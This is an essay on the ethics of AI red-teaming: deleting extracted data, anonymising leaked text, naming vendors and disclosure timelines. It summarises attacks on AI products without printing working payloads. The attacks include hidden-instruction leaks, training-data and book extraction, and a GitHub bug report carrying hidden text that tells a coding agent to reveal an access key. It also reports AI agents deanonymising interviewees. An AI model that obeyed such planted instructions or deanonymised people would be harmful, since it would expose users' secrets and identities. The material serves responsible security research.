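In the strict sense, a tester has deleted extracted material when she has destroyed every copy she controls, had every recipient do the same, and listed any copies she can't reach. "We deleted the data" can also be used more loosely, to mean that someone emptied a folder.

Her working copies are the simplest to destroy, but they end up in more places than people expect, including saved replies, spreadsheets, a screenshot in a draft and the file she emailed to a co-author. Backups take more planning because a university may copy her laptop every night and keep the copies for months, and she can't delete a single file from them. If she encrypts the material from the start and keeps the key somewhere that isn't backed up, she can make every backup of it unreadable by destroying the key.

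The vendor's logs also hold the replies the tester received, and she can clear her account's history but not those logs. This hardly matters when the text was the vendor's own, but it matters more when a test exposes third parties' secrets in readable form. The hidden reasoning was decoded on the vendors' services, so their logs may now contain plain-text passwords that were previously encrypted.

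Using a model to sort the material can create another copy. Panfilov and colleagues used a language model to check which passages contained private information, in what they describe as an isolated environment. A tester who sends such passages to a commercial model gives another company a copy, which it will keep for as long as its own rules allow. She can avoid this by running a downloadable model on her own computer.

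Researchers can usually keep statistics. A count of 33 passwords exposes no one, although a table with a row for "Welsh tutors in Leeds" might expose a particular teacher. A model trained on extracted material does not count as a statistic because it can reproduce what it learned, which is also what makes Tamber and colleagues' copies valuable.

Testers can't delete extracted information from their memory. The width of gpt-3.5-turbo, for example, is one number, and the people who worked on the attack presumably still know it. Testers can protect this kind of information by promising not to use or repeat it, and they should put that promise in writing, especially if they work for a competitor.

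### When the clock starts

Organisations that invite reports of flaws often tell testers to delete the data they took, but they set the deadline in different ways. Two Dutch policies, the *Responsible Disclosure scheme* of the engineers' institute KIVI and the *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* of the company SDB Groep, make distinctions that a one-line rule would miss.

Portugal's Decree-Law 125/2025 exempts good-faith testers from punishment if they use proportionate methods, copy no data unnecessarily and delete what they obtained within ten days after the owner fixes the flaw, according to Woolslayer (2025) in *A Safer Future for Security Research*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers* gives the same deadline and adds that testers must keep the data confidential until they delete it. The decree took effect on 3 April 2026, according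 to the law firm Garrigues' *new legal framework for cibersecurity*.

| Rule | When the tester must delete | Where it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Portugal's decree (Woolslayer) | Within 10 days of the fix | No deadline if the fix never comes |
| Belgium's procedure (Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium) | Within a reasonable time after the report; personal data as soon as the procedure ends | "Reasonable" is open to argument |
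| Bits of Freedom's policy (NCSC) | As soon as the group has resolved the flaw | No deadline if the fix never comes |
| KIVI | Soon after the report, once KIVI can reproduce the problem | KIVI can delay by not replying |
| SDB Groep | At first, whatever the report does not need; the rest once the leak is closed | The second part may never fall due |

A deletion deadline that starts when the fault is fixed suits ordinary software, where faults can be repaired, but works badly for AI products. If vendors can't stop hidden instructions leaking, as *Just Ask* concludes, the student's ten days would never begin, and she could keep the letting agency's password indefinitely without breaking the rule. A deadline that starts when she reports the fault avoids this problem, but may come before the vendor has understood what she found.

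SDB Groep's rule comes closest to what an AI tester needs. The vendor has no use for most of the data she holds on the first evening, so she can destroy that part then. For the rest, she could combine KIVI's condition with a deadline, deleting the data once the vendor has reproduced the flaw, or after, say, 90 days at the latest, unless a court or regulator requires her to keep it.

Keeping material can itself be an offence. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium warns that, outside its reporting procedure, it is illegal to hold information about a flaw if it was obtained through an unauthorised intrusion, even if someone else carried out the intrusion.

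### Reasons to keep the data

Scientists object that nobody can check a result once the data are gone. After Panfilov and colleagues reported the flaw they found, they could no longer carry out the attack. With the secrets deleted too, an outsider can't recount the 182 credentials or find out how often the judging model mistook a made-up password for a real one. Carlini and colleagues lost less by deleting their data, because anyone can still repeat their experiments on the six downloadable models. This is another reason to begin a study with downloadable models.

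A tester may also need evidence to defend herself if the vendor denies the flaw or accuses her of taking ten thousand records when she took one. The Belgian centre recommends that testers log what they do and send the log with their report. A log of times, accounts and requests, without the product's replies, will usually be enough.

She may also have a legal duty to keep the material. If the vendor threatens to sue, deleting the files could look like destroying evidence, and a court may hold it against her. Belgium's procedure lets a tester hold data until legal proceedings end, provided she keeps it secure. In Portugal, if a company fixed a flaw and sued soon after, she would have a ten-day deletion limit to meet while the lawsuit was in progress. She should ask a lawyer before the ten days are up, and in the meantime hand the files to the lawyer or seal them so that she can't open them.

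European data protection law gives a tester reason to keep little personal data, and also to keep a record of what she holds. The Belgian centre says that a tester who handles personal data takes on the duties of a "data controller", the person legally responsible for it. She must hold as little as possible, preferably encrypted and anonymised. If she loses personal data in a way that could put people at risk, she must tell the organisation and the data protection authority within 72 hours. To describe what was on a stolen laptop, she needs an inventory kept somewhere else.

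The strongest reason to delay deletion is to warn victims, who would bear the harm if the tester deleted the data early for the sake of a clear conscience. This justifies keeping whatever identifies the victim until somebody has sent the warning, but rarely the secret itself.

### Hashes, redacted samples and sealed copies

One way to keep evidence without keeping the text is to store a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same code, and no one can practically recover a long random text from its code. If the student saves a dated hash of the hidden instructions and deletes the instructions, the vendor can later hash its original and confirm that she had the same text.

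Hashes work well for digital keys, which are long and random. A platform could compare a list of hashes with the keys in its users' files and warn the owners, without the tester handing over the keys. Hashes don't protect anything short or predictable. A ten-digit telephone number has only ten billion possible values, so a computer can quickly hash them all and find the match. Publishing a hash of gpt-3.5-turbo's width would have revealed the width in the same way. A hash also changes completely if one character differs, and models often make small mistakes when they reproduce a text. The hash of the student's version may therefore not match the hash of the vendor's, even if the leak was real.

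If Panfilov and colleagues had kept a redacted sample of 200 randomly chosen passages, with every name and password replaced by a label, another researcher could have checked whether the judging model classified them sensibly. This wouldn't prove the totals, but it would show whether they were believable, which is what most readers want to know. But someone has to read the passages to redact them properly.

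A sealed copy preserves all the extracted data, but it is one more copy that could be stolen. The vendor is a sensible choice to hold its own secrets, because it already has them. OpenAI learned nothing new about its models from the attack data, and it could confirm the result. But a vendor shouldn't be relied on to keep evidence against itself, because it might lose the file when a dispute begins. It also has no right to collect other people's passwords merely because its product leaked them.

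A university's ethics board is more independent, but such boards review research plans, and few have a safe place to store live credentials. A hobbyist has no board. One workable arrangement is to give the board an encrypted file and give the key to someone else, such as a lawyer or a national cybersecurity centre, so that neither can read the file alone. Both destroy what they hold on a set date. This takes some effort to set up, so it makes sense for a study whose numbers will influence policy but would be excessive for two sentences extracted from a language tutor.

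For live passwords, getting the owner to change them is better than any of these methods. The old password is then harmless, and the tester can keep the record as evidence or delete it without much worry.

### Why outsiders can rarely check

Carlini and colleagues write that they deleted everything. There is no particular reason to doubt them, but there is no way to confirm it either, because copying a file leaves no mark that an outsider could look for. An inspector could establish that a wiped disk is empty, but not that nobody had copied it the week before. A certificate of deletion is worth something, since a false one could end the signer's career or lead to a lawsuit, but it is still a statement by the person whose word is in question.

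Testers can make the claim easier to believe by never holding a copy of the data. The student could run her attack on a machine that the vendor or her university controls and that releases only totals. Or a colleague could watch her delete the files and sign a statement confirming it. If the vendor controls the machine, however, it can also monitor her work and switch the machine off, so she would give up some of the independence that makes an outside test useful.

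How much a red-teamer extracts is much easier to check than whether she later deletes it. The vendor's logs may show how many requests she sent and what came back. OpenAI could in principle have counted the queries against gpt-3.5-turbo and seen that the researchers stopped after extracting the model's width. But a builder couldn't tell from any log whether Wei and Xue still have her instructions.

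## Anonymising examples and deciding what to publish

A tester who deletes the material she extracted still has to convince readers that it leaked. They will want to see examples, and the most convincing example is often the one that exposes someone the most.

### One message, published five ways

Suppose the doctoral student's test of the letting agency's assistant returned this message from a tenant, and her software saved it automatically: "This is Carys Beynon, 14 Tanner's Row. I have dialysis on Tuesdays and Fridays, and on Thursdays I run the harp club at the library, so could the boiler engineer come on a Wednesday? The key safe code is 4471."

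| Method | What the student would publish |
|---|---|
| Redaction | "This is [name], [address]. I have dialysis on Tuesdays and Fridays, and on Thursdays I run the harp club at the library, so could the boiler engineer come on a Wednesday? The key safe code is [code]." |
| Pseudonyms | "This is Tenant 12, Address 7. I have dialysis on Tuesdays and Fridays, and on Thursdays I run the harp club at the library, so could the boiler engineer come on a Wednesday? The key safe code is Code 3." |
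| Paraphrase | A tenant with regular medical appointments asked for a repair on a particular day and gave a code that opens the property. |
| Synthetic example | Invented example: "This is Martin Hale, 2 Example Street. I have physiotherapy on Mondays, so could the plumber come on Thursday? The alarm code is 0000." |
| Aggregate counts | Of 40 replies, 6 contained a tenant's message. Three of those mentioned the tenant's health and 2 contained an entry code. |

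Redaction replaces the details that the student picks out with labels and keeps the rest of the wording, so the example is still good evidence, although readers can't check what the labels replaced. Carlini and colleagues masked contact details this way in their GPT-2 paper. But the student has to recognise everything that could identify the tenant, and might overlook a harp club because it is neither a name nor an address. If the club is left in, anyone who knows it would learn that its organiser is on dialysis.

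Replacing a name with a pseudonym hides no more than redacting it, but it shows readers which messages mention the same person. If "Tenant 12" appears in four messages, readers can tell that the leak exposed one person four times, but they can also combine the messages to learn more about her.

A paraphrase hides the exact wording, which somebody could search for, and can leave out the harp club. But readers then have to trust the student's summary. "Regular medical appointments" could mean dialysis or a course of dental work, and the difference affects how serious the leak was.

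A synthetic example exposes no tenant if the student makes it up from scratch. It shows readers what kind of information leaked, but is not evidence that anything did. She must label it clearly, because invented text can be convincing. In *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026), 30 people tried to tell AI-written interviews from real ones and were right 49.3% of the time, no better than guessing. Changing a few details of a real message is not enough to protect the tenant. Wen and Li based each of their 822 synthetic interviews on a real person's public information, and the best AI models named the right person in almost half of them.

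Aggregate counts hide individual messages, and they are the only one of the five methods that shows how common the problem was. However, readers cannot judge whether the student classified the messages sensibly. A small count can also identify someone. If the paper names the agency and the agency has nine tenants, "one tenant on dialysis" may be enough to identify that person.

The student can avoid most of these drawbacks if the leaked record is one she planted in a second account of her own, because she can then print the reply in full without exposing a real tenant's data. When she can't do that, a count and a labelled synthetic example will usually be enough, especially if the vendor confirms the leak.

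### What AI models can work out from anonymised text

Redaction protects people less now than it did when identifying the writer of an anonymous text took a skilled person hours. Researchers used interviews that Anthropic published on 4 December 2025 to test how much AI had changed this. An AI interviewer had asked 1,250 people how they used AI at work, and Anthropic had removed some identifying details.

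Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, focused on the 125 interviews with scientists. One AI model picked out 24 that discussed published work, and another searched the web for the publications. The second model rated its matches for seven interviews as high-confidence, and Li accepted six after reading the interviews and publications. Some matches were to theses, which have a single author, while a match to a jointly written paper narrowed the interviewee down to a few people. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

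Being identified could hurt these people. Some had criticised colleagues, admitted to doubts about their own technical skills or described uses of AI that might break their institution's rules. The day after the release, Li wrote to Anthropic suggesting that it take the interviews down and ask participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of the raw transcripts and had been advised to leave out identifying details if they wanted anonymity. It described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". By 8 January it had clarified the dataset's description and left the interviews online.

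Consent is a serious justification for publishing the interviews, though the AI interviewer had also assured participants from the general workforce that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them. A red-teamer can't use this justification, because the people in leaked conversations never agreed to publication.

A team led by ETH Zurich then tested the method on 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026, *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*). These users had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, so the team could check their identities. An AI model summarised each user's posts and removed names, links and account handles. An AI agent with web access then tried to identify the user from what was left. It named 226 of the 338 (67%) correctly and 25 incorrectly, and mostly declined to guess at the rest.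 Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

People who link to their LinkedIn profiles are not trying hard to stay anonymous, so the agent would probably identify fewer people who are trying to. The team also tested the agent on 33 of Anthropic's interviews with scientists, who had some expectation of anonymity. The team judged nine identifications correct and two wrong, but had no list of participants to check them against.

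In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues split each Reddit user's comments about films into two profiles and tried to match them. They set the method so that 90% of its matches were right, and it found 3.1% of the users who had mentioned one film in both profiles and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. A sentence from a leaked conversation is therefore much safer to publish than a page, but several excerpts under one pseudonym may be as revealing as a page.

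As far as anyone has shown, most of the people Anthropic interviewed are still anonymous. Wen and Li went through all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. This is some comfort to a tester who wants to publish one short excerpt, but she can't easily tell whether hers can be matched to a person, and she can't take it back if it becomes identifiable later. Li points out that more of the scientists may become identifiable as their current work appears in print.

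*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) tested three kinds of editing on 53 interviews from the same set, all of which AI could trace to one person or a small group. Three AI models then tried to trace the edited versions. After ordinary software had removed names and similar details, the models still identified between 26 and 40 of the 53. An earlier AI rewriting method reduced this to between 10 and 12. The paper's own method, which looks for details that would help a web search and rewrites only those passages, reduced it to between zero and seven.

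That method kept between 72% and 76% of the information the researchers had marked as useful, mostly connections between participants' backgrounds and what they said. Losing a quarter of that information would hurt a study of how scientists work, but a security paper can lose far more if it only has to show that a health detail leaked.

Replacing identifying details with plausible false ones protects people only partially. It halved the models' average accuracy in Wen and Li's tests, but several models detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors.

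A tester could ask an AI model to identify the person in her excerpt before she publishes it. If the model succeeds, she should rewrite the excerpt or drop it. If she uses a downloadable model without web access, no other company sees the text, but the test is weaker. Using only what the models had learned in training, three such models identified between 15% and 28% of Wen and Li's interviewees. Someone with a search engine may still be able to identify the person in an excerpt that passes this test.

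The evidence favours not quoting real private conversations unless the exact wording proves something that a paraphrase can't. In that case, the tester should quote the shortest passage that makes the point and remove names and unusual combinations of facts.

### Vendors and small builders

A vendor doesn't need anonymity in the way the tenant does. Its customers need to know which product has the flaw so that they can stop pasting contracts into it or turn off the faulty feature. The vendor also sells the service and can usually do more than anyone else to repair it, so it should answer for the flaw in public. Calling it "a leading AI company" instead of naming it casts suspicion on its competitors. The risk that the name will show criminals where to look is mainly a reason to delay publication until the vendor has had time to act.

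A tester who names a vendor must report her findings fairly. Ahmed and colleagues named the four vendors in their book experiments and warned repeatedly that their figures were not a ranking, because they had used different settings for each model. GPT-4.1 produced very little of the first Harry Potter novel in the main experiment, but the researchers recovered more when they started again at each chapter and retried after refusals. Someone who saw only the chart could easily conclude that OpenAI's safeguards were the best of the four.

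Most of the reasons for naming a vendor don't apply to the retired teacher who built the language tutor. If the platform is at fault, she can't fix the flaw, and her pupils can't protect themselves by switching to another tutor on the same platform. Her business may carry her name, so a published claim that her tutor is insecure could damage her reputation for years. Naming her would also show competitors whose instructions they could copy.

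The case for naming a small builder is stronger if she is harming her users. Parents would need to know if her tutor were secretly collecting children's addresses. Wei and Xue had a similar reason to name the assistants that collected unnecessary data, but not the ones they listed for having identical instructions. Before naming a small builder, a tester should ask her for an explanation and check that she, rather than the platform, is responsible. A tester should treat a builder the size of McKinsey as a vendor, and its clients need to know about a flaw.

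### Suspected wrongdoers

*Do Not Mention This to the User*, the February 2026 study of add-ons for AI agents, protected the identities even of people who appeared to be attacking others. Its researchers examined 98,380 add-ons and confirmed that 157 were malicious. They gave each malicious add-on a code, withheld its author's name and links to its files, and printed simplified snippets instead of working attacks. Anyone who wants the full samples has to state an institution and a purpose and promise not to pass them on.

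The researchers were partly worried about accusing honest developers, and their results suggest that this worry was justified. When they ran the suspicious add-ons in isolation, 762 set off at least one alarm. They could not confirm that 605 of these were malicious, and most of the 605 were harmless tools, such as password managers and security-testing programs.

The codes also let readers see that a single publisher was behind 85 of the 157 malicious add-ons, which blacking out every name would have hidden.

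This caution disadvantaged people who had already installed one of the add-ons. The registries removed all 157, but that doesn't delete them from anybody's computer, and users can't tell from a code which ones to uninstall. The researchers could have published the add-ons' names and withheld their authors'. Instead they made an awkward compromise by printing several add-ons' real names beside the codes, which makes those add-ons easier to trace but still doesn't give users a complete list.

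In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched about 143 million bug reports, proposed changes and comments on GitHub for text that AI agents can see but human readers can't. They confirmed 43 attacks, including a false bug report with instructions for a project's agent to reveal one of its access keys. They masked usernames and replaced credentials with placeholders, but released the hostile text as they had found it, with a warning never to give it to an agent that can act.

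They released the attacks because developers need real ones to test their defences. The release probably added little danger, since 34 of the 43 attacks were still on GitHub in November 2026. Nakibly and Babo also tried all of them on five AI models in a simulation. Four obeyed none, and a small, fast one obeyed eight, at least in part. Those eight are useful to an attacker but more useful to the people running that model. The add-on researchers had a stronger case for restricting their samples, which included programs that could take control of a user's computer.

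Masking the usernames did not fully hide who posted the attacks, because the paper lists each attack with the project's name and an item number. A reader can open any that are still online and see who posted it. One account had posted eleven of the attacks in its own projects, and the list includes the account's name. Some of the people listed may not be criminals, since six of the attacks sent data to services that security researchers like to use. Nakibly and Babo counted these as attacks because the services can receive real secrets.

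There was a good reason to make the paper's findings checkable. An AI classifier had labelled 1,019 items as attacks, and people who reviewed them by hand agreed about only 32. But 19 of the 43 attacks were aimed at projects run by large technology companies. The paper could have named those projects and used codes for the hobbyists' projects, with the full list available to other researchers on request.

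### When the information was already public

Nakibly and Babo point out that all the attacks they published were already public when they collected them. Testers often use this argument. It seems conclusive if privacy means secrecy, but the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum defines privacy differently.

Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, argues that every setting has norms about information and that breaking them violates privacy, whether or not the information was secret. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, explains that some of these norms cover what is appropriate to reveal in a setting and others cover where the information may go next. Bit by Bit's *6.6.3 Privacy* contrasts a doctor who shares a patient's records with another doctor, which few patients mind, with one who sells them to a marketing company.

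Under the theory, judging a flow of information means considering its subject, sender and recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared. In *Privacy of Public Data*, Martin and Nissenbaum use this to reject dividing information into private and public and protecting only the private.

Suppose Carys Beynon had told the harp club on its public web page that she was on dialysis and might have to cancel some Thursdays. The members needed to know. If the student quotes the post in a security paper, the subject and the information stay the same, but the sender, the readers and the purpose change. The paper might also put her illness next to her address and mention that she keeps a key outside. A burglar could have found each fact separately, but he is more likely to use them if they are already collected.

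Lermen and colleagues also refused to release their collection of Hacker News and Reddit profiles, or their code, even though the profiles were public and many of the users had identified themselves. They didn't think real people's profiles should become research material for others to download. They acknowledged that this makes it harder for other scientists to check the results.

Contextual integrity is hard to apply because somebody has to say what the norms are. Few norms are settled for leaked AI conversations, and people who behave badly in public would like a norm against repeating what they did. The theory still allows some new uses of public information. If someone hides an instruction in a bug report to make other people's agents misbehave, publishing it to warn the people who run such agents fits the purpose of a bug tracker. Naming the person who wrote it is harder to justify,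 unless the name helps somebody avoid another attack.

Under this theory, consent is also less decisive than companies often assume. Nissenbaum's *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011) offers the theory as an alternative to relying on people's acceptance of privacy notices. The scientists in Anthropic's dataset had agreed to publication, but they could hardly have expected that, for 50 cents, a stranger would match their names to their complaints about colleagues.

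The fact that information is already public still counts in favour of publishing it. Repeating a company's press release harms nobody, and withholding text that every attacker has already read may only handicap defenders. A tester should ask who would see the information only because of her paper, and what they could do with it.

### Books and the people who own them

Anonymising does little for the owners of copyrighted books, because the text and the owner's name are already public. Owners care about who may copy the text. Ahmed and colleagues therefore published complete comparisons only for *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had also reproduced more than 94% of *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel, but these are still in copyright in the United States, so the researchers gave only scores and word counts for them.

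The complete comparisons are better evidence than the scores. The model reproduced 97.5% of *The Great Gatsby*, for example, but the comparison shows that it also repeated long stretches, so the output wasn't a clean copy. Readers can't inspect the Harry Potter result in the same way. A vendor might also object that its safeguards were never meant to block public-domain books. The researchers partly met this objection by printing short passages that other models had reproduced from *The Hobbit* and *The Catcher in the Rye*, both in copyright. These passages show that protected text got past the safeguards, without giving readers a whole book.

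Authors and publishers are third parties to such a test, but unlike most third parties, they may want the tester to keep what she extracted. A dated transcript of a model reproducing a novel could be very valuable evidence for the novel's copyright owner. Judges in two American lawsuits remarked on the lack of such evidence. In a case that the music-rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI, a German court found that both a model's output and the text memorised inside it can be infringing copies. OpenAI has appealed.

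A transcript's owner may also be unable to produce another one. Ahmed and colleagues waited 90 days before publishing, and by then Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Claude's app. Deleting the transcripts to be tidy could have destroyed evidence that nobody could recreate, which would have benefited the vendor most.

Some owners would rather not have another copy of their book on a university's computers, particularly if they don't plan to sue. A tester can write to the publisher of each book that a model reproduced at length, explain what she has and offer the transcript for that book alone. Until she gets an answer, she can keep the transcript sealed, with a record of the date, model and settings. This is practical for thirteen well-known books, but it would be much harder for the thousands of web pages that a model may also have memorised, many of which have no named author.

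## Whom to tell first and how long to wait

A tester who has decided what to publish still has to decide when to publish it and whom to tell first. Under coordinated disclosure, she first tells the people who can fix the flaw, then publishes after an agreed or announced period. Under full disclosure, she publishes everything immediately, so the vendor learns the details at the same time as its customers and potential attackers. Under non-disclosure, she tells only the vendor or nobody, and never publishes.

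Full disclosure lets users protect themselves immediately, perhaps by deleting files they stored with the assistant, but it also gives criminals a working attack before the vendor has a defence. Non-disclosure keeps the attack from criminals only until one of them finds it independently, and meanwhile users can't take the flaw into account. Coordinated disclosure gives the vendor time to fix the flaw, with a deadline to discourage delay.

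### How 90 days became usual

The researchers at Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, once let vendors choose when to publish a flaw. Google Project Zero (2019) says they did this for more than ten years, many fixes took over six months, and vendors never fixed some flaws. The team now tells each vendor in its first report that it will publish after 90 days.

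When Google (2015) applied its 90-day deadline to the rest of the company, it cited Yahoo's 90-day policy and the 120 days allowed by ZDI, a programme that pays researchers for reports of flaws. A New Zealand government manual, GCSB's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy (VDP)*, now describes 90 days as the period vendors and government agencies commonly use.

Google's Project Zero says it wanted its 90-day deadline to be ambitious, fair and achievable. Nobody derived the number from a measurement of how long repairs take. By July 2025 the team had set 90-day deadlines for 2,131 flaws and had published only 95 of them without a fix. Vendors can therefore usually meet a 90-day deadline when Google sets it, but 60 days might have worked as well. A student's report may also get less attention than Google's. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors have prioritized its reports over others that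 came without a deadline.

Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw. If the vendor meets that deadline, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details so that users can install the new version. A vendor that is nearly ready can ask for 14 extra days. If criminals are already using the flaw, the 90 days shrink to seven, because secrecy then hides the danger from users more than it protects them.

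Project Zero also argues that publishing an unfixed flaw gives attackers little help. The disclosure usually reveals only one part of an attack, it says, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could have found another way in. This argument is weaker for chatbots, where the whole attack may be a paragraph that anyone can paste. If the deadline passes without a fix, the tester should therefore describe the flaw and its effects but usually withhold the exact wording of the attack.

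She could also tell the public that a flaw exists long before she explains it. Since July 2025, Project Zero has announced, within a week of reporting a flaw, the vendor and product affected, the date of the report and the date the deadline expires. Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) expresses "mixed feelings" about the change. Such an announcement reveals little about a large product, since everyone assumes that complex software has flaws. The same announcement about the letting agency's assistant would draw thieves to a small product with very few places to look for the flaw.

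### Where AI flaws fit badly

The 90-day routine works best when one company can write a specific repair and deliver it to everyone. Many AI flaws have no such repair. If *Just Ask* is right that no vendor can keep hidden instructions secret, no waiting period will be long enough for vendors to fix the problem. The wait can still be useful if someone tells builders about the flaw, because they can use the time to remove passwords from their instructions.

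Some flaws affect several vendors. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) warns that a report often reaches only one developer when many have the same problem, and proposes a central office to pass reports on. When a jailbreak works on four companies' models, the tester should write to all four on the same day and give them the same deadline. Otherwise, the first company to publish an account of its fix could expose the other three. Project Zero normally refuses to share reports with other affected organisations, because sharing has led to leaks and slower fixes, but those organisations are mostly waiting for someone else's fix, whereas each AI company has to make its own.

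The case for delaying disclosure is weakest for faults of behaviour. Suppose an assistant tends to encourage people who describe starving themselves. No attacker is involved, so keeping the fault secret protects nobody from attack. The vendor is the only party that clearly gains from the delay, while parents lose time in which they could have chosen a different product.

### Transluce's answer

On 27 August 2026, Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, adopted a *Responsible Disclosure Policy* with different rules for the two kinds of problem. Under the policy, a problem is a security vulnerability if people widely agree that it is undesirable, if malicious users could soon do real harm with it, and if a specific, feasible fix exists. These vulnerabilities include a few severe weaknesses in safeguards, such as universal jailbreaks. Transluce will generally tell the developer about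 a vulnerability first and publish within 60 days, unless both sides agree to wait longer and the developer is making an honest effort to fix it. Transluce may also warn other developers whose systems could have the same vulnerability.

Transluce calls most other problems behavioural flaws, including flattery, manipulation and bad responses to users in distress. It decides case by case whether to give the developer advance notice, based on whether a fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether withholding the finding would protect the public or just stop people choosing a safer product.

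This division handles the assistant that encourages starvation well, but leaked hidden instructions don't fit clearly into any one category. Criminals can exploit the leak, as they can a security flaw, but it may have no specific fix, so Transluce's definition would exclude it. The answers to the case-by-case questions then conflict, because the lack of a fix is a reason to publish at once, while builders' instructions contain passwords that make it safer to wait. A tester could resolve this by basing the wait on how long builders need to protect themselves.

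Vendors may reasonably object that "case by case" lets an evaluator surprise them whenever it likes, since a vendor that sees a draft can correct mistakes in it. But a vendor with advance notice can also train its model to pass the specific examples in the report and then announce that it has solved the problem. Transluce may hold back some of its test material to check whether a fix works more generally.

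Transluce may give no advance notice to a vendor that lacks a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, or that has repeatedly retaliated against researchers. This protects the tester, because a vendor that learns of a report early can close her account or threaten a lawsuit before anyone else has read it. It also gives vendors a reason to adopt safe harbours. However, customers, who did not write the vendor's legal policy, would suffer if a security flaw became public before the vendor could repair it. The exception is therefore easy to defend if the product has only behaved badly, but hard to justify if it has leaked conversations. A tester who finds a leak and fears retaliation can ask a national cybersecurity centre to pass on her report anonymously.

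### The standard behind the policy

Transluce wrote its policy to meet AEF-1, a standard for independent AI evaluations that the AI Evaluator Forum published on 4 December 2025. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the forum. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists eight founding members, including METR and RAND, and notes that the European AI Office endorsed the standard's main provisions.

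Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, write that AEF-1 expects evaluators to have enough access to the model, enough computing power and time, and freedom to choose their methods and present their results. Requirement 5.4 adds that evaluators must publish and follow a disclosure policy. As Transluce describes it, the requirement sets no number of days, so the 60-day limit appears to be Transluce's own choice.

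SecureBio, another founding member, shows its reports to developers before publication so that they can mark confidential business information, but it does not let them remove unfavourable findings. This is a sensible limit for any vendor given advance notice.

The standard does less to address evaluators' reasons for pleasing a vendor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that its checklist covers staff who work for the vendor or a direct competitor during the evaluation, but not those with a pending job offer. He also argues that the standard cannot deal with evaluators' hopes of being invited back. Either could make an evaluator too ready to agree when a vendor requests more time. A published limit on waiting helps a little, because outsiders can see when an evaluator has exceeded it and ask why.

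### ChatGPT's training data, 2023

Testers were applying the deadline for disclosing software flaws to AI well before anyone wrote a policy like Transluce's. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found that an unusual kind of request made ChatGPT stop responding like an assistant and repeat text from its training data about 150 times as often as in normal use. For about $200, they recovered more than 10,000 passages, which they confirmed by searching nine terabytes of web text.

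The researchers discovered the flaw on 11 July and told OpenAI 50 days later, on 30 August. They then gave the company 90 days before publishing the paper on 28 November, so the public learned of the flaw 140 days after its discovery.

Part of that delay is easy to excuse. Nasr and colleagues did not realise at first that the strange output was memorised text, and they needed evidence before making such a serious claim. But in early August several other people independently noticed the same behaviour, and at least one posted about it on Twitter. They had not recognised the output as training data either, but any of them might have done so at any time. The researchers could have sent OpenAI a short preliminary warning with little effort and supplied the proof later.

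It is also unclear what 90 days could achieve. OpenAI could block that kind of request, but the memorised text would still be in the model, where another attack could extract it. Nasr and colleagues thought publication was safe by then, partly because the attack had not worked on any other commercial model they tried. They also wanted to warn companies against training models on private records without extreme safeguards, and that warning was useful whether or not OpenAI had finished its repair.

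The researchers also told the makers of the downloadable models they had studied. A deadline helps even less with these models, because nobody can recall copies already downloaded. Ahmed and colleagues still followed the 90-day custom for their book study.

### Anthropic's shorter deadlines

In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (16 November 2026), Anthropic cut its waiting period from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for all others. The change applies to reports that Anthropic sends from 1 January 2027 about flaws in other people's software. It does not set a waiting period for outsiders who want to publish a flaw in Claude.

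If the recipient of a report doesn't reply within 15 days, Anthropic will aim to turn to an outside coordinator. It used to wait 30 days. It will publish full technical details 30 days after a fix becomes available, down from 45. Its deadline for flaws that attackers are already exploiting is still seven days.

Anthropic gives two reasons for a shorter wait. AI models can now help write fixes, so vendors can work faster. And if one model can find a flaw, another probably will, so a flaw that used to stay secret for months may now stay secret for weeks. Anthropic says rediscovery is becoming more common but gives no figures. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes a recent case that supports this claim. The security firm Calif used an OpenAI model to find one of two serious flaws in PHP, the language behind many websites, and another firm, Wiz, independently found both.

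The PHP case is also awkward because the response to the flaws took two months, even with OpenAI's help. Besides writing a repair, someone has to test it, adapt it for older versions and get it onto other people's machines, and many of the volunteers who maintain free software do this in the evenings. Anthropic promises to suggest a repair where it can, to agree on a manageable pace before sending a project a large batch, and to allow more time for flaws that nobody can fix quickly. It also admits that some of its own serious reports are still unpublished after more than 90 days, and it has given those maintainers another 30 days. If the old deadline was too short for some projects, or too awkward for Anthropic to enforce, a deadline one-third as long will cause the same problem more often.

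The argument about rediscovery is at least as strong for flaws in AI products. Other people independently found both the ChatGPT behaviour and the flaw that Carlini and colleagues used to measure OpenAI's models.

The argument about faster repairs applies only in part. A vendor that runs its own service can add a filter and protect every customer the same day, because customers don't have to install anything. That makes 30 days generous for a fault that shows one customer another's files. But a filter may stop one version of an attack and miss the next, and a deeper repair can mean training a new model. A tester could reasonably set 30 days for a fault that exposes files and allow longer for a flaw that needs a deeper repair, if the vendor shows her what it is doing.

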